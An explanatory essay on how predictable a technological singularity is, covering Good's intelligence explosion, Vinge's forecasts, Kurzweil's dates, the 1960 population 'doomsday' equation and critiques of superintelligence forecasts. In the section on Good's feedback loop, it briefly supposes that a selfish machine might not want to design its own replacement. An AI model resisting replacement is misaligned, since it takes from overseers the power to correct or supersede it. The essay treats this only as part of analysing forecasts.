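# How predictable a technological singularity is, and which outcomes its forecasters allow

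## What a technological singularity is, and what its forecasters claim

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period of extremely fast change set off by the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Scientists, science-fiction writers and futurists have forecast one since the 1960s. Some expect it to come from machines that design better machines, and others from people who extend their own minds with computers or biology.

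The forecasts partly overlap with transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human biological limits. Transhumanism is mainly a view about what is possible and worth wanting, whereas a singularity is a possible event that some transhumanists doubt will happen.

### Transhumanism and the main authors

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, traced the word "transhumanism" to the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that the human species could transcend itself as a whole if it wished. In version 2.1 of the *Transhumanist FAQ*, published by the World Transhumanist Association, Bostrom (2003) defined transhumanism in two ways. It is a movement that holds that it is possible and desirable to fundamentally improve the human condition, above all through technologies that end ageing and enhance human capacities.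 It is also the study of the potential benefits and dangers of such technologies. He used "superintelligence" for an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly all fields, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill.

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through a 1958 memoir, in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress so fast that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, took up the term. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first use of the idea in print. He spread the idea ten years later with a talk, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). Vinge thought that von Neumann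 had still meant ordinary progress, whereas he considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would merely get a glut of technical riches.

Two other authors matter as much. The British statistician I. J. Good made the argument that most later forecasts rely on, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the idea its largest audience with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

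### Good's feedback loop

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, but one with that of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. Engineers could educate this last machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop "explosively", by which Good meant far faster than it ever had before.

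Good recognized that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead. Machine intelligence might also have a ceiling, which would leave people with devices that were superb at retrieving information but uninspired at everything else. He thought such a ceiling unlikely but admitted that he might be wrong.

In 1965 he gave the argument its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs as follows, with one step that Good left implicit and that the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spelled out (the fourth):

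1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any human could.
4. If humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it could design a machine better than itself.
5. Its successor could do the same, and so on, which gives an "intelligence explosion".

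The argument shows only that each machine could create a more intelligent one. An explosion happens only if each machine does so. Chalmers made this condition explicit in a version with three levels. He wrote "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything, such as a nuclear war, that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. The argument also assumes that intelligence is one thing that can be measured and compared across systems, which Chalmers granted a critic could reject.

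Good treated the design of machines as a single activity. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, splits it into three feedback loops: better software, better chip technology and greater chip production. Delays are shortest for software, where a new cycle needs only the training of a new model, and longest for chip production, which requires building factories. An explosion could therefore involve software alone or require all three loops, and its speed would differ greatly between the two cases.

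Chalmers also distinguished Good's loop from a "speed explosion", an idea he credited to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that designers need two years of working time to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … sums to four, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If each generation were also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence would pass every finite level by the same date. Chalmers noted that physics prevents this from literally happening, but he thought that speed and intelligence might still end up far beyond the human range.

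### Vinge's four routes

Good wrote mainly about machines. Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The interface between a person and a computer might become so intimate that the user would count as superhumanly intelligent.
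- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge took the existence of four routes as a further reason to be confident that one would succeed. But by his own account, the first three depend largely on continued progress in computer hardware, and all three would suffer if that progress stopped. The number of routes therefore supports his confidence less than it would if they were independent.

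He grouped networks and interfaces together as "intelligence amplification" and thought it was probably a much easier route than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest design problems in humans. He estimated that in 1993 a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test. He recommended chess tournaments for human-computer teams and research on direct links between nerves and silicon. He had hoped that amplification would also prove clearly safer, but concluded that he could not promise this.

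### Three meanings of one word

In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book, Kurzweil defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He based this on his "law of accelerating returns", according to which each stage of technology speeds up the next. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the rate does double smoothly every decade, the total is about 14,800 years, which is the same order of magnitude. He expected the process to end in a merger of people with their technology. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong, in *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, considered this definition vaguer than the older one, the arrival of machine superintelligence.

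Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, sorted such usages into three schools in a 2007 essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute. He gave each school a core claim and a bolder one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart |
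| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the resulting future will differ in kind from the present | Only a mind at least as intelligent could know what a superhuman mind will do, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that can improve intelligence will use the gain to improve it further | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and superintelligence follows quickly | Good, Yudkowsky |

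The threshold of one in the last row works as it does in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers an average of 0.5 more, a single improvement leads to a total of two, including the first, before the process dies out. At 0.9, the process also dies out, but the total is ten. Above one, it grows until it meets a physical limit. Good's five steps do not show whether the real average is above or below one.

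Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, using Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, to describe the year 2099 after smarter-than-human AI has arrived contradicts the strong claims of two schools. The strong event-horizon claim rules out any such prediction, and under the strong intelligence-explosion claim, progress would by then be much faster than Moore's law.

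Chalmers distinguished three senses of "singularity" that differ slightly from Yudkowsky's schools. The loose sense is ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, which combines two of those schools. The moderate sense, which Chalmers adopted, is an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, at any speed. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. Kurzweil has always rejected the strict sense. In 2005 he wrote that growth rates would stay finite and only look vertical, and in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he called the word a metaphor.

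These differences can change whether a forecast is true. The timetable on the cover of Kurzweil's sequel has AI passing human levels by the end of the 2020s, becoming superintelligent during the 2030s, and connecting directly with human brains by 2045. If events follow that timetable, the forecast "the singularity will come in the 2030s" would be true in Vinge's sense, or even a little late, because superhuman intelligence would exist by then. It would be false in Kurzweil's sense. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* gives his reasoning from 2005 that events of the early 2030s would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough, whereas by the 2040s each year's new computing capacity would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. In Chalmers's moderate sense, the answer would also depend on whether machines had designed their own successors,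 which the timetable does not specify.

### Four questions about prediction

Predicting a singularity involves four questions: whether it will happen, when, what the world will be like afterwards, and how good that world will be. Forecasters often answer them together, but each answer needs its own support.

Vinge was confident that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because competition between states and firms would drive it. He also took seriously the possibility that it can't happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the machines of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. Hardware progress would then level off, and the singularity would never happen. In 2007 he devoted a talk to the possibility that no singularity occurs.

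Transhumanists do not agree on the probability either. Bostrom wrote in the FAQ that they "differ widely" on it, and that almost all of those who do expect a singularity place it in this century. Two years later he wrote that some transhumanists think a singularity is likely, while others think it more probable that AI will never bring any very sudden and dramatic change. He gave no survey figures, but he was describing his own movement, in the FAQ for its association. Because transhumanists share no single forecast, only the forecasts of particular people can be checked against events.

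Whether a singularity will happen is a separate question from when. Good guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century. He was wrong, but his error doesn't affect the strength of his five-step argument. Chalmers let "before long" mean "within centuries" rather than decades, and his conclusion still follows. Forecasters who give a precise date usually assume that the event will happen.

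A sudden change can still be predictable. Bostrom pointed out that unpredictability is "logically distinct from abruptness of development" and needs its own argument. One of Kurzweil's examples shows this, although he used it for another purpose. Lily pads that double every few days cover less than 1 per cent of a lake, and seven doublings later they cover all of it. The lake's owner is shocked on returning from holiday, but anyone who knew the doubling time could have worked out both the day and the result.

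What the later world would be like and whether it would be good are also separate questions. Good opened his 1965 paper by stating that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In its conclusion, reproduced in organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good, he expected the machine to transform society "in an unimaginable way". He therefore judged the machine necessary without claiming to know what kind of society it would produce. Kurzweil described the merger of humans and machines at length but called the coming epoch "neither utopian nor dystopian". Chalmers listed both the cure of all known diseases and the end of the human race as possible results of the same intelligence explosion.

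In his best-known sentence, Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that man need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vinge included this condition when he quoted the sentence, but Chalmers and Bostrom both ended the quotation just before it. Their shortened versions make the promise unconditional and omit the question of whether the outcome would be good, though both wrote about the dangers elsewhere. The Singularity Institute was more careful to separate whether an intelligence explosion would happen from whether it would be good. It expected one, admitted that it did not know exactly when, and declined to predict whether it would go well, since a predetermined outcome would leave no point in trying to intervene.

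## How precisely the date can be forecast

The most exact date in the literature on singularities is Friday, 13 November 2026. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science* in 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that the human population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and his co-authors were two of his students. Their forecast was about population, but a common model of an intelligence explosion uses the same mathematics. The date has now passed, so we can examine how well the formula fitted, how long it kept working and why it stopped.

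### The doomsday equation

If each member of a population adds new members at a constant rate, the population grows exponentially and its doubling time stays the same. Biologists often assume instead that the rate falls as the population becomes denser, because its members compete for food. The population then levels off in an S-shaped curve, which describes fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well. Von Foerster and his students assumed that for humans the rate rises with population, because people can communicate and form coalitions, which may make a larger population better at overcoming the hazards of nature.

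Let N be the number of people, t the date, and a the yearly growth per person (births minus deaths). The derivation has four steps:

1. The growth rate rises with a power of the population: a = a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants.
2. The population therefore grows by dN/dt = aN = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).
3. Integration gives kN^(−1/k) = a₀(t₀ − t), where t₀ is a fixed date that depends on the starting population.
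4. Solving for N gives N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, with K = (k/a₀)^k.

As t approaches t₀, the denominator shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity. This date is the paper's "doomsday". The growth is hyperbolic, and its doubling time keeps shrinking. When k is 1, each doubling takes half the remaining time. A population of 3 billion with 66 years to go reaches 6 billion with 33 years to go and 12 billion with 16.5 years to go.

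To find the constants, the authors collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and fitted the curve by least squares. They obtained t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990 ± 0.009. The root mean square deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7 per cent.

They also calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted doomsday with the same formula and the population figures of their own time. Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 the margin was about 10 years. The shrinking margin means the forecast is getting more accurate only if the population stays on the same curve, and no data from before 1960 could test that.

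### How the formula fared

The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates. The last figure comes from *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

| Year | Years left on 1 January | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 36.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 26.9 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
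| 2020 | 6.9 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 0.9 | 205 | 8.3 |

In 1990 the formula was still only about 6 per cent too low. The economist Javier Birchenall reviewed its record in *Science* in 2026. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity on a Friday Next Month* (2026) quotes his finding that hyperbolic growth did better than demographers' conventional projections, which repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s. *Papers on World Population* lists Stuart Umpleby's 1987 follow-up, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. The formula overtook the actual population at about that time, and within 25 years it was too high by a factor of more than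 three.

The formula had been wrong about the growth rate for much longer. It implies a yearly rate of k divided by the number of years left, which rises from 1.5 per cent in 1960 to 2.7 per cent in 1990. Growth actually peaked in the 1960s and then slowed, as Shendruk (2026) pointed out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. But the population still grew by an average of 1.9 per cent a year over those three decades, against 2.0 per cent in the formula, so the totals continued to match for more than twenty years after the formula's central assumption had failed.

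That assumption was a feedback loop in which more people would cooperate better and live better, and better living conditions would produce still more people. Living conditions did improve, but families became smaller. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

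Birchenall argues more generally that von Foerster mistook the demographic features of his own time for permanent ones. An observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated the trend since the Neolithic would have made a similar mistake and expected today's population by the year 1000. Growth had therefore fallen behind its trend at least once before, but a single smooth curve through two thousand years of rough estimates hides such breaks. According to Interia's *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (2026), the United Nations' latest projection is that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline.

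### What the good fit did and did not show

A deviation of 7 per cent over two millennia is good evidence that population growth had been speeding up, because an exponential curve, with its fixed doubling time, could not have followed the data so closely. The fit is much weaker evidence for a particular date. *End of the world in 2026?* includes an interactive model that lets readers change the constants and judge the fit by eye. With doomsday around 2100 and k = 1.17, the curve still looks reasonably good, because a later date and a higher k partly offset each other over the years with data. The margin of ±5.50 years measures only the scatter around one type of curve, not the chance that the population would stop following it.

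The formula has the same problem when run backwards. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is conceivable, but it puts a population of one at about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster and his students reported this result themselves and explained that the idea of people communicating loses its meaning so far back. Because the formula breaks down when extended too far into the past, it may also break down when extended into the future.

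The exact day, 13 November, was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, as Cohen told Gibbs. The statistical margin runs from May 2021 to May 2032. *Time* reported in *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population. Luis Rocha, who had discussed the paper with him, described it as tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). On Rocha's account, von Foerster wanted to show that a model with fixed constants is hopeless for a system that adapts, and to persuade people to limit population growth before finite resources limited it.

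Readers at the time could not easily tell whether von Foerster was joking. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern (2026) described the article as a sensation in newspapers and magazines worldwide. When mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* to attack it, von Foerster defended it vigorously. MacEachern found in von Foerster's papers that he once wrote a withering reply to a letter, then had to revise it in a hurry because the letter's author had been joking too. The exact day made the forecast memorable but no more accurate, and according to SciTechDaily, textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography cited the equation for three decades, usually at face value.

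The paper's subtitle also contained a condition: the population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia" [sic]. Time listed others, including that humanity would avoid a large-scale disaster such as a nuclear war. The authors also proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to stop the growth. It would have had to cut the birth rate to about half, and the rate has since fallen roughly that far without such a mechanism. Strictly speaking, events did not refute the forecast, because its condition failed. But the condition also makes the date less useful. To know whether to expect doomsday in 2026, a reader in 1960 had to know whether the trend would continue, and the equation could not predict that.

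### The dates for superhuman intelligence

Most forecasters of a technological singularity have been less exact. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky put the singularity in 2021, but he later disowned the estimate. Kurzweil forecasts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. La República's *Un científico predice una fusión entre la humanidad y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) traces the first date to 1999, and Mediafax's *„Profetul" singularității* traces the second to his 2005 book. He kept both in his 2024 sequel.

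| Forecaster | Forecast made | Date | Event | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | By 2000 | Ultraintelligent machine | Wrong |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Superhuman intelligence | Open for four more years |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | 2021 | Singularity | Disowned, and the date has passed |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | 2029 | Human-level AI | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2045 | Singularity | Open |

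Vinge's forecast is right only if something with greater-than-human intelligence exists by the end of 2030, whichever of his four routes leads to it. High test scores would not be enough, because Vinge estimated that a well-educated person with a good workstation could already achieve them in 1993. Nor would superiority in a single field, since computers could calculate faster than people long before then.

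Vinge did not list the abilities that would count, so people may still disagree in 2031 about whether he was right. Disagreement is especially likely over his network route, because someone could describe almost any well-connected research community as a network that has "woken up" with its users. Good's definition is stricter because it covers all intellectual activities, and a machine that met it by the end of 2030 would clearly prove Vinge right. If machines were better than people at much intellectual work but not all of it, whether his forecast was right would depend on the threshold.

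Kurzweil has not changed his date for human-level AI in 27 years. La República notes that many experts considered it too bold in 1999 and that the progress of generative AI has made it look less far-fetched. His date for the singularity is harder to check because it depends on how much human intelligence will have grown. La República and Mediafax both report that he expects it to grow a million-fold by 2045. That takes about 20 doublings. If they began in 2029, each would have to take less than ten months. If each took two years, the traditional pace for computer chips, they would last until 2069.

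### Where a date comes from

Von Foerster's curve gave a date directly because hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a definite time. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so a forecaster who extrapolates an exponential trend has to choose a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain, and work out when the curve will cross it. The accuracy of that date depends on both the threshold and the doubling time.

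If the estimated threshold is ten times too low, reaching the true one takes 3.3 more doublings, which delays the date by only about seven years when each doubling takes two years. But some errors could be far larger. Vinge considered it possible that the gap between computer and brain was ten orders of magnitude, which would take 33 doublings, or 66 years, to close at the same pace. An error in the doubling time applies to every doubling, so its effect on the date grows with the distance to the threshold.

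The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), showed how much the forecast date depends on the type of growth. If intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would take 20 years. In a hyperbolic model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months. Thorstad considers hyperbolic growth the most common model of an intelligence explosion, but also an extraordinarily strong assumption. He cites von Foerster's population forecast as a warning.

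### Testing the extrapolation

Extrapolating a date requires assuming that the trend is real, that it will continue, and that the growing quantity is the one that matters. The population trend was real but did not continue.

The trend in computer hardware is also real. By Thorstad's figures, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, or 25 doublings. But because this growth is exponential, the trend alone does not single out a date for a singularity.

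Thorstad doubts that such growth will continue long enough to cause an intelligence explosion, mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easily caught fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

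Defenders of an intelligence explosion can reply that drugs and crops do not improve the researchers who develop them, whereas better AI might. Thorstad answers that ideas become harder to find because of the problem, not the researcher, so smarter researchers will also use up the easy discoveries. Both points can be true, and an intelligence explosion then depends on whether researchers' ability grows faster than the problem's difficulty.

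Bostrom's model expresses this as a fraction. The speed at which intelligence improves equals "optimization power", the amount of skilled design effort, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of improvement. Suppose that AI systems do all the design work, so that design effort rises in proportion to their intelligence, I. Three cases show how much then depends on recalcitrance:

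- If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, then dI/dt is proportional to I². This is von Foerster's equation with k = 1, and it leads to infinity at a finite date.
- If recalcitrance stays constant, dI/dt is proportional to I and growth is exponential.
- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, dI/dt is constant and intelligence grows in a straight line.

Bostrom supported the hyperbolic case with Moore's law. If a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under constant human effort, the effort needed for each unit of improvement must be falling in inverse proportion to its capacity. Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant. He cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Chip makers kept Moore's law going only by putting far more labour and money into research.

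This objection is weaker than it appears. Thorstad counts the effort per doubling, whereas Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort per unit. Over those 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, a two- to three-million-fold increase, while research effort rose only 18-fold. Each added transistor therefore took far less effort than before, and recalcitrance fell roughly as I^(−0.8) rather than I^(−1). If design ability grew in proportion to transistor counts, dI/dt would be proportional to I^1.8, and growth would still be hyperbolic.

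The argument therefore depends on whether transistor counts measure the right thing, and Thorstad argues that they do not. If intelligence had risen in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent since 1972, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He also cites Neil Thompson and colleagues' survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In each field, computing power rose exponentially while performance rose at best linearly. If the ability to design AI follows the same pattern, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

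This is Thorstad's strongest point, but it depends on the scale. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, with a lead of 400 points corresponding to odds of about ten to one. A player who gains points at a steady rate therefore improves the odds of beating a fixed opponent exponentially. No one has shown which scale is right for measuring the ability to design better AI. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure that rises exponentially, and judged in 2024 that they had not yet offered a plausible one. Any new way of measuring AI could change that judgement.

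Chalmers argued more directly for rapid growth. He proposed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person but designed a computer, where an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also doubts that intelligence alone set Turing apart, since some of his contemporaries were probably more intelligent but could not have designed what he did. The example shows that a small difference between designers can matter greatly at one moment, but it is little evidence that this will remain true over many generations of machines.

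Two of Thorstad's objections don't depend on any measure of intelligence. The first is that bottlenecks limit how much faster a process can become. If engineers can speed up only nine hours of a ten-hour program, it can't become more than ten times faster, because the last hour remains. Improving AI may also require mines, chip factories and power plants, and people can't make all of these thousands of times faster overnight. The second objection is that physical limits constrain hardware. The smallest transistors are already about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and packing more of them together creates heat that a circuit can't get rid of. Thorstad accepts that engineers may find ways around some limits, but he expects growth to slow while they look for them.

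These obstacles could delay or weaken an intelligence explosion, but they don't provide another date. A bottleneck that delayed progress by ten years would make Kurzweil's 2045 date wrong without refuting Good's argument. Thorstad argues that we should initially consider an explosion improbable, because growth of this kind is so unusual, and that its defenders have not given strong enough evidence to raise that probability. He does not claim that an explosion is impossible.

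He also grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. His objections therefore have little bearing on Kurzweil's date of 2029. They apply to what comes afterwards, and so to 2045. Someone who accepts all of them could still expect human-level AI soon, followed by decades of ordinary progress.

### Single dates and ranges

Forecasts that state a range are easier to judge than those that give a single year. Vinge's 25-year range allows for more uncertainty than Kurzweil's 2045, though Vinge did not say how likely he thought the event was to fall outside it. In two 2016 surveys of AI researchers that Thorstad cites, the median respondents put even odds on human-level AI by the 2050s, but their dates for 90 per cent confidence were more than 40 years apart. In one of the surveys, the answers also depended to some extent on the wording of the question.

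Shendruk, who collected about 280 dated predictions of the end of the world, observed that the most prominent warnings today usually describe risks and probabilities rather than give a date. She considers the probabilities people attach to an AI catastrophe worthless. But for the arrival of a new technology, a probability for each year has one clear advantage over a single date, because it also shows how uncertain the forecaster is. Von Foerster's margin of ±5.50 years left out the largest uncertainty, which was whether people would continue to have as many children. A range for the singularity has the same gap if it covers only the pace of a trend and assumes the trend will last.

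## Whether the world afterwards can be predicted

A forecaster could get the date of a singularity right and still know nothing about the world that follows. Vinge thought that everyone is in this position, because the minds that shape that world will be beyond human understanding. This is the event-horizon claim. The argument for it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. After a singularity, minds much more intelligent than ours will decide what happens.
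2. To predict such a mind, a forecaster must be as intelligent as it is.
3. Present humans therefore cannot predict what will happen after a singularity.

### Vinge's wording

In 1993 Vinge described the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science fiction writers had noticed the problem first, because they tried to work out in detail what technology would do. They had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now they met "an opaque wall across the future" much sooner. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), Vinge wrote that events after a singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". He added that this makes long-term thinking impractical, almost by definition, if a singularity is coming.

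Between these two statements, Vinge used milder words. In 1998 he claimed only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, called the aftermath "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than earlier advances. Unlike the flatworm comparison, this wording allows for some prediction.

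His explanation of the word "singularity" fits the mild version better. He borrowed the word from mathematics and physics, and took it to mean a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. The failure of one model does not show that every other model will fail.

"Unimaginable" is also different from "unpredictable". Nobody can imagine what the centre of the Sun feels like, but astronomers can predict how much light the Sun will give off next year. Bostrom drew a similar distinction in 1998, writing that people might know that a future civilization will arrange matter to produce as much pleasure as possible and still have no idea what its pleasures would feel like.

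### The 1998 discussion

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. He hoped that a debate about one author's concept would be more critical than the usual wide-ranging conversations. Thirteen people commented, Vinge replied, and a two-week open debate followed on the Extropians mailing list, a transhumanist forum.

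The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned the first premise. He argued that great intelligence does not always bring power or the wish for it, citing his fellow physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. Superintelligent machines might occupy a niche that people do not care about, and human life would then stay about as predictable as it is now. Vinge agreed that people and superhumans could plausibly coexist. He suggested that the machines might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data rates could be higher, but feared that "second and third rate superhumans" would remain on Earth.

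Most of the criticism concerned the second premise, which surprised Vinge because, in his experience, people usually doubted that machines could reach human intelligence at all. Hanson objected to Vinge's comparison of humans with goldfish, which he had used before the flatworm. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans have a general language and sciences of the mind, so a more capable mind could probably explain itself to them, or they could work out its general nature themselves. On this view, the one large step is from no abstract thought to some, and humans have already taken it.

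Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He still supported the strong claim by intuition, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible. He thought the conscious part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, while the rest of its mind gave it extraordinarily good intuition. People already rely on mental processes they are not aware of, so they can imagine such a creature fairly well.

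The event-horizon claim is about people as they are now, and someone who expects to be enhanced may not consider it a permanent limit. One participant in the open debate observed that people who become more intelligent will see further ahead, so the limit of their vision will keep receding. Vinge accepted that "horizon" is the better word for someone who becomes greater than human, but he preferred "singularity" because the change might be too large for a person to remain the same individual throughout. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo developing into a child.

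Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and that their remaining dispute was about timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that if our descendants kept improving their technology for another billion years, we would find their world very hard to envision. Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

A week later Hanson gave up the attempt at a focused debate. In the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge said that the form of the post-human environment is "not at all specified or restricted". Hanson replied that Vinge seemed to mean little more than that big changes will come with superhumans. The complaint is fair, because Vinge was modest enough not to invent details, but this left his claim almost impossible to test, since hardly any later world would contradict it.

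### Predicting a stronger player

Chess shows that the second premise is only partly right, because a spectator can be almost certain who will win without being able to foresee the moves. When a computer program plays an opponent rated 800 points lower, its expected score under the usual rating system is about 99 per cent, so even an ordinary player can predict the winner. But someone who guessed each of the program's moves correctly half the time would get 40 in a row right only about once in a trillion games. Anyone who could always name the program's next move could play as well as the program by making those moves.

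The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned this last point into a proof in *Unpredictability of AI* (2020). Suppose a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

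The proof rules out only exact and consistent prediction of specific actions, and Yampolskiy accepts that people could still predict them better than chance. He also does not show that any particular decision is unpredictable. For example, a beginner can predict a world champion's move when only one move is legal. The proof also requires the prediction to come before the event. Someone with a copy of the program and unlimited paper could in principle calculate its next decision by hand, but would finish long after the program had acted.

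Chess therefore refutes the second premise for outcomes but supports it for exact sequences of actions. The spectator can predict the outcome only because they know the program's goal. If someone had secretly set the program to lose, its skill would make a defeat almost certain, and a spectator who did not know the setting could not predict the result from the program's strength. Similarly, forecasters who know that a mind will be powerful after a singularity can expect it to get what it wants, but they can predict the outcome only if they also know what it wants.

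In the open debate, the programmer Hal Finney tested the premise on a much larger gap in intelligence, the one between insects and humans. Insects know nothing of human thought, but their instincts amount to a simple model of the world that often holds for people. Butterflies avoid large animals, some of which would catch them. Fleas, lice and cockroaches have long thrived alongside humans. Finney concluded that we might predict posthumans in the same way, at a level of detail that suits our own minds.

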